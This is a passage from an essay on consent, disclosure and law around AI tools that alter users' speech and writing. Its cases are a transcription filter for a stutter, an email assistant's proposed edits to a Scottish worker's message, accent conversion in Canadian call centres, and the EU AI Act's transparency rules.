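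Im and colleagues propose periodic checks in which the system asks whether the person still wants something to happen. *AI-induced sexual harassment* similarly argues that people must be able to give and withdraw consent throughout their dealings with a chatbot. But a monthly question would soon annoy Morag, and she would stop reading it. It makes more sense to ask when the software changes. The supplier could run the same few hundred sentences through the old and new versions and compare what each removes. If the new version only catches more "um"s, a line in the release notes is enough. If it removes a new kind of word, the supplier should ask her again. Until she answers, it should keep the old behaviour or, if it can't, give her the verbatim transcript.

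### Asking about a disability without guessing it

Even a considerate question from transcription software, such as "You seem to stutter. Should transcripts keep it?", comes after the software has classified the speaker. It may also have stored the result and shown it to everyone who can see her screen. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) criticises companies for thinking about consent only after people have come to harm. Asking permission only after inferring a disability is a similar mistake.

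A detector that decides whom to ask would also often be wrong. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 stutter, and the detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Of the 59 people asked, only 9 stutter, or about 15%, and the rest learn that the system flagged their speech as a problem.

A better question to ask every user is "When you repeat a sound or a word, should the transcript keep the repetition?" Everyone repeats themselves sometimes, so the question doesn't imply anything about the person answering. Each user answers it once, in a few seconds. The system then stores a preference rather than a diagnosis, but it should still keep the preference private because it could hint at a stutter. Similarly, an email assistant can ask Ewan whether he wants suggestions for softer wording without asking whether he is autistic.

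Some adjustments don't require asking the user. A voice assistant could wait longer for everyone to finish speaking, or let each user set the wait. Anyone who wants a speech recogniser adapted to their stutter can ask for it.

### Twelve changes to one email

Morag writes to her manager, Fiona, on a busy afternoon in December 2026:

> Fiona,
>
> The Reid claim needs sorted by Friday 10 December. I recieved the garage's estimate on Wendesday and I've spoke to the the customer. The garage want £1,540 and say there price won't change. I think that's fair, so I'll tell him we'll pay £1,450. The hire car is outwith his policy, so we are now paying for it.
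>
> Morag

She clicks "check". The language model behind the assistant proposes 12 changes, and the assistant sorts them before she sees anything.

| | Proposed change | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "recieved" to "received" | Fixes it and lists it |
| 2 | "Wendesday" to "Wednesday" | Fixes it and lists it |
| 3 | "the the" to "the" | Fixes it and lists it |
| 4 | "there price" to "their price" | Fixes it and lists it |
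| 5 | "needs sorted" to "needs to be sorted" | Leaves her wording |
| 6 | "I've spoke" to "I've spoken" | Leaves her wording |
| 7 | "outwith" to "outside" | Leaves her wording |
| 8 | Add "I hope you're well" | Leaves it out |
| 9 | Delete "I think" | Leaves her wording |
| 10 | "Friday 10" to "Friday 11 December" | Asks |
| 11 | "£1,450" to "£1,540" | Asks |
| 12 | "now paying" to "not paying" | Asks |

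The first four are slips. They appear in a short list under the email, each with a button to undo it.

Changes 5 to 7 would replace ordinary Scottish grammar and vocabulary. The assistant recognises these forms because other people use them and because they appear in her earlier emails, which it has her permission to use. Changes 8 and 9 affect how friendly and how certain she sounds. Deleting "I think" would alter her meaning a little, but the assistant has no reason to ask her about it because nothing suggests that she wrote it by mistake.

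The last three need an answer because the email contradicts itself or the calendar, and only Morag knows which part is right. The 10th is a Thursday, so either the day or the date is wrong. She may have swapped two digits in £1,450 or taken something off the garage's price. If the hire car is outwith the policy, "now" is probably a typing mistake for "not", though the company may have decided to pay anyway. A wrong guess here could tell Fiona the opposite of what Morag meant, even though changing "now" looks like fixing a slip.

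The assistant shows the questions together, each with the wording in her draft beside the alternative. It preselects neither, because she is in a hurry and might well accept whatever it had picked. At five seconds each, the three questions take her 15 seconds, and all 12 would have taken a minute. For most of her emails, the assistant will ask no questions. If she presses "send" without answering, it reminds her once and then sends her own wording.

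*Voice Under Revision* suggests that telling the model to preserve her voice wouldn't be enough. Instead, the model returns a list of edits, each with the exact words to remove and insert. An ordinary program then applies the edits that the rules allow and discards the rest. Under one rule, an edit that changes a number, a date, a name or a negative never counts as a slip, even if the model labels it as one.

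The model will still make mistakes. If it labels "I've spoke" as a slip, the correction appears in the list, and Morag can restore her words with one click. The assistant then leaves that phrase alone. It stores the phrase and her decision, without a label such as "Scottish", on a page that she can open and Fiona can't. Morag can delete any entry, or choose to see standard forms as suggestions. The assistant also keeps each original draft for a month, so she can check what it changed.

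Her settings can differ by reader. When she writes to a customer in Kent, who may never have seen the word "outwith", the assistant can suggest "outside" and explain why. If she accepts, it can ask whether to do the same for other customers in England, and her emails to Fiona stay as they are.

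## Telling the other party, and what the law requires

If Morag agrees to the voice filter, her company still has to decide what to tell her callers. Her consent covers what the software does to her voice, but it doesn't determine whether callers are entitled to know about it. And if the company never asked Morag, telling every caller wouldn't make up for that.

The caller's claim to be told about an accent filter is weaker than it may seem. People don't expect an actor who lost her regional accent at drama school to announce it, and call-centre workers with trained accents don't announce theirs. But a filter, unlike a trained accent, can turn "fifteen" into "fifty" without the agent hearing it. A converted voice can also lead callers to believe something that matters to them, such as that their account details are staying in their own country. That possibility led to a public dispute in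 Canada in 2026.

### Telus Digital and Tomato.ai

Telus Digital, a subsidiary of Telus, one of Canada's three big telecoms companies, runs call centres for Telus and other businesses. In June 2025 it announced on its website that it was working with Tomato.ai, which makes accent conversion software, to "reduce accent-related friction", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*.

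The announcement drew wide attention only the next spring. On 30 April 2026 Roch Leblanc of the union Unifor told a parliamentary committee that at least one of the big three was using AI to mask the accents of offshore agents. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he said overseas agents had demonstrated the software to union members on calls between agents. He asked for a ban on using AI to deceive Canadians, and for a right to speak to a human based in Canada.

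Leblanc was speaking for three unions with over 32,000 telecoms workers, and he said automation and offshoring had eliminated more than 20,000 jobs in the industry in 10 to 15 years. The unions therefore want customers to notice when work has moved abroad. That doesn't make their objection wrong, but they don't represent the agents whose accents the software changes. MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*, relaying The Globe and Mail, quotes a union president's second-hand account of one such agent, who laughed while switching a Filipino accent off and on.

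Rogers and Bell, the other two companies, told Global News that they didn't use AI in this way. Telus Digital replied later, in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, that the software made calls more efficient and that many agents had reported more positive conversations. It also said that it was not currently using the tool on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada, which leaves open whether customers of the other businesses it serves hear converted voices.

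Telus Digital also promised clearer messages to customers about its AI, including "tools designed to improve voice clarity and transmission quality". A caller who heard that phrase would probably think of a better phone line, not a different accent. There seems to be no public report that the messages have started. *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (St. Pierre, 2026) reports that in November, 3,000 Telus workers ratified a contract that includes commitments on possibly bringing work back to Canada. Those commitments address the unions' worry about jobs, but not what callers know about the voice they hear.

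In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso (2026) argue that the software discriminates against agents and misrepresents their identity to customers. They also doubt that it is meant to help customers understand agents, because how strong an accent sounds is a poor guide to how well people understand it, and there is no public evidence that Telus Digital uses the tool on agents from Newfoundland or French-speaking Quebec.

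### What to tell people without exposing the speaker

Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, suggested to Canadian HR Reporter that companies announce voice processing the way they already announce call recording. She thinks hiding it deceives customers and that agents should be able to choose whether to use it.

The wording of the disclosure matters. "This agent's accent has been changed" reveals that the agent has an accent, which the filter was meant to keep from affecting the call. "This agent uses software for a stutter" is worse because it discloses what may be a disability. A recorded message before every call could instead say, "You will be speaking to a person. Some of our staff use software that changes how their voices sound." That gives the caller a reason to check a number and, as long as more than one or two people use the software,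 doesn't single anyone out.

Often the caller needs a fact other than how Morag sounds at home. If she cares which country her data goes to, the company can tell her where its call centres are. This may expose agents abroad to some of the hostility they hoped to avoid, but the customer still has a legitimate interest in where her data goes. If she needs the right amount for her excess, the company can text it to her.

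In Kirk's experiment, listeners mistook fewer synthetic voices for human ones after a warning, so even a general recorded message might also make callers suspicious of agents who use no filter. Babel and Cardoso expect callers to treat agents worse if the callers think the accent is fake or that no real person is there. Morag's company could test this in its trial by playing the message on a random half of shifts and comparing how often callers become abusive with and without it.

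Disclosure is easier with transcripts. Someone who relies on a transcript as a record of what people said has a good claim to know that software tidied it. A line at the top of every transcript, such as "Repetitions and fillers removed", discloses this without revealing who stutters.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, audio, images and video. Deployers, who use the systems in their work, must tell people when they are exposed to a deep fake.

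The marking duty doesn't apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms with examples. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The translations are now available on its download page, last updated on 5 November. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

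An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main changes, according to the law firm Cooley, include later deadlines for high-risk systems and some new prohibitions. A supplier whose product was already on sale in August should check the transitional rules before assuming it has to mark everything now.

Britain is outside the EU, but Article 50 would still apply to Morag's company if it foresaw that people in the EU would hear the software's output, for instance because it also insures drivers in Dublin. The company, not Morag, would have the duties of a deployer, because she uses the filter on the company's instructions.

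### A spelling fix, a dialect rewrite and a converted voice

Changing "recieved" to "received" is clearly exempt. The guidelines list spellchecking and grammar correction that leave meaning and style alone.

"Needs sorted" is a harder case. According to the European Commission, standard editing removes "obvious technical or grammatical linguistic errors", and an edit goes too far if it materially changes a text's meaning, style or intent. The supplier would say that it corrected Morag's grammar. A linguist would reply that there was no error, so the assistant changed her style. But adding two words is hardly a material change, so the supplier would probably win.

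Changing "She be working late" to "She is working late" shouldn't be exempt from marking, because it alters the meaning. But a supplier whose tool treats habitual "be" as an error won't know it has anything to mark. Recognising dialects as varieties in their own right might not help, because the guidelines also exempt AI translations and the supplier could call its rewrite a translation into standard English.

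If the assistant rewrites a whole email, the supplier is more likely to have to mark it. The guidelines give the example of rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three must change. Under the general test, however, a material effect on meaning, style *or* intent is enough. It is therefore unclear whether the supplier must mark a thorough rewrite into standard English that keeps every fact.

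Marking would help Morag little in any case, because it lets software detect that AI produced or altered the text but doesn't show her which words changed. Deployers must tell readers about AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines exclude professional correspondence and internal messages, and everything Morag's assistants changed that day was one or the other.

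The voice filter is the most likely of the three to fall under Article 50. The guidelines give no example of accent conversion, but they say that generating realistic speech "in a specific person's voice" requires marking, and a converter generates speech in the agent's own voice. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the guidelines could cover single-purpose tools such as voice cloners. Noise reduction that only makes speech clearer is exempt, but a supplier would be stretching the term to describe accent conversion that way, because the software replaces the speaker's vowels and consonants and leaves background noise alone.

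The European Commission allows an exception for live content that people hear once and nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible. Call centres that record calls can't use this exception, and any that rely on it must still make callers aware of the AI.

The employer may have to tell callers anyway, if a converted voice counts as a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated sound or pictures that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Under the guidelines, a radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less noise is not a deep fake if the software leaves the speakers' words and "their way of speaking" unchanged. Accent conversion is meant to change the way of speaking. An employer could answer that a real agent chooses every word, so the call is authentic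 in the respects that matter to the caller. Until a regulator or court decides, the cautious course is to tell callers at the start of the call, because a sentence in the terms of use wouldn't be enough.

The guidelines exempt assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into speech, such as a speech-generating device with a custom voice, because the meaning stays the same. A filter that Morag chose for her stutter might qualify, but one that also neutralised her accent would be harder to defend as assistive.

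The exempt list also includes transcriptions of conversations. The same reasoning applies to a verbatim transcript, and usually to one that leaves out a stutter. It doesn't apply to the transcript that dropped Morag's "maybe", but the list doesn't distinguish between them.

### Accent and disability in discrimination law

Discrimination law affects whether an employer may require workers to use an accent filter. The main statutes in the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada don't list accent as a protected trait, so a worker has to connect it to one they do list, usually national or ethnic origin.

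In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on national origin, and courts look carefully at decisions based on accent because accent is so closely linked to national origin. An employer can still act on an accent that materially interferes with the job, but customers' preference for American voices is not a defence. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a Filipino applicant had the top score on the written test for a clerk's job but lost his case because the work meant constantly talking to the public and the interviewers had found him hard to understand.

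Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes national origins in its definition of race, and courts treat Scottish and English as different national origins. In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024), an appeal tribunal held that comments about someone's accent can amount to racial harassment even if the speaker wasn't motivated by race. Morag's company would take a legal risk if it imposed a filter only on Scottish staff. If it imposed the filter on everyone, staff from a group that suffered a particular disadvantage could still sue, and the company would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act does not separately protect a Dundee accent as distinct from an Edinburgh one.

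EU law bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, but its race directive doesn't cover unequal treatment based on nationality, so a worker would have to show that her accent is linked to her ethnicity. Canadian telecoms companies come under the federal Canadian Human Rights Act, which bans discrimination based on national or ethnic origin. To justify a discriminatory rule under the act, an employer has to show that the rule is reasonably necessary for the work and that accommodating the worker would cause undue hardship. Quebec's human rights charter also bans discrimination based on language.

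Disability has more direct protection, because all four systems name it and require employers to make reasonable adjustments. Whether a stutter qualifies depends on how much it affects the person, though American law lists speaking and communicating among the major life activities it considers. Giving Morag a filter she asks for could be a reasonable adjustment, but ordering her to use one so that callers won't hear her stutter could be evidence of discrimination. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a worker doesn't have to accept an accommodation she doesn't want, but she may lose the Act's protection if she can't do the essential parts of the job without it.

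There seems to be no reported ruling on compulsory accent conversion, so this reasoning relies on older cases. An employer defending a rule that requires it would need evidence that callers couldn't understand the staff, and that better microphones or noise cancellation hadn't solved the problem. The employer would also have to explain which accents it filtered. Some companies may already have such a rule, since Shawn Zhang, a co-founder of Sanas, told Canadian HR Reporter that some clients prefer to deploy its software for all agents instead of letting them opt out.

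These laws offer the least protection to the people most likely to face such a rule. Title VII doesn't protect non-citizens who work outside the United States, and British and Canadian law generally doesn't cover local staff in Manila or Bangalore, so these workers have to rely on the law where they work.

### Bills on call centres

In July 2025 the US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require call-center agents to state their location at the start of a call, require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service, and let customers ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. The bill will lapse if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced similar bills since 2011, and the earlier ones failed.

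A location rule would resolve much of the Canadian unions' complaint, since a customer would know she had reached Manila however the agent sounded. It would not address a filter on Morag's line, where the caller and the agent may both be in Dundee. The unions asked for disclosure of both AI and offshoring. When Global News covered the dispute, the federal government had promised to address transparency in its upcoming AI strategy, but it was unclear whether companies would have to disclose altered voices.

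### Corrections that no rule reaches

None of these rules requires an assistant to tell Morag that it changed "needs sorted" or softened her complaint about the wrong file. They also don't require a transcriber to tell her that it removed her stutter or her "maybe". Article 50 is mainly about people who see or hear the output, and discrimination law usually matters only once someone can show she was worse off.

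Data protection law in the EU and Britain gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which might help Morag if the minutes misquote her, but she would first have to notice the error. Even without a new law, her employer can require in its contract with the supplier that the software keep the original and list every change where she can see it.
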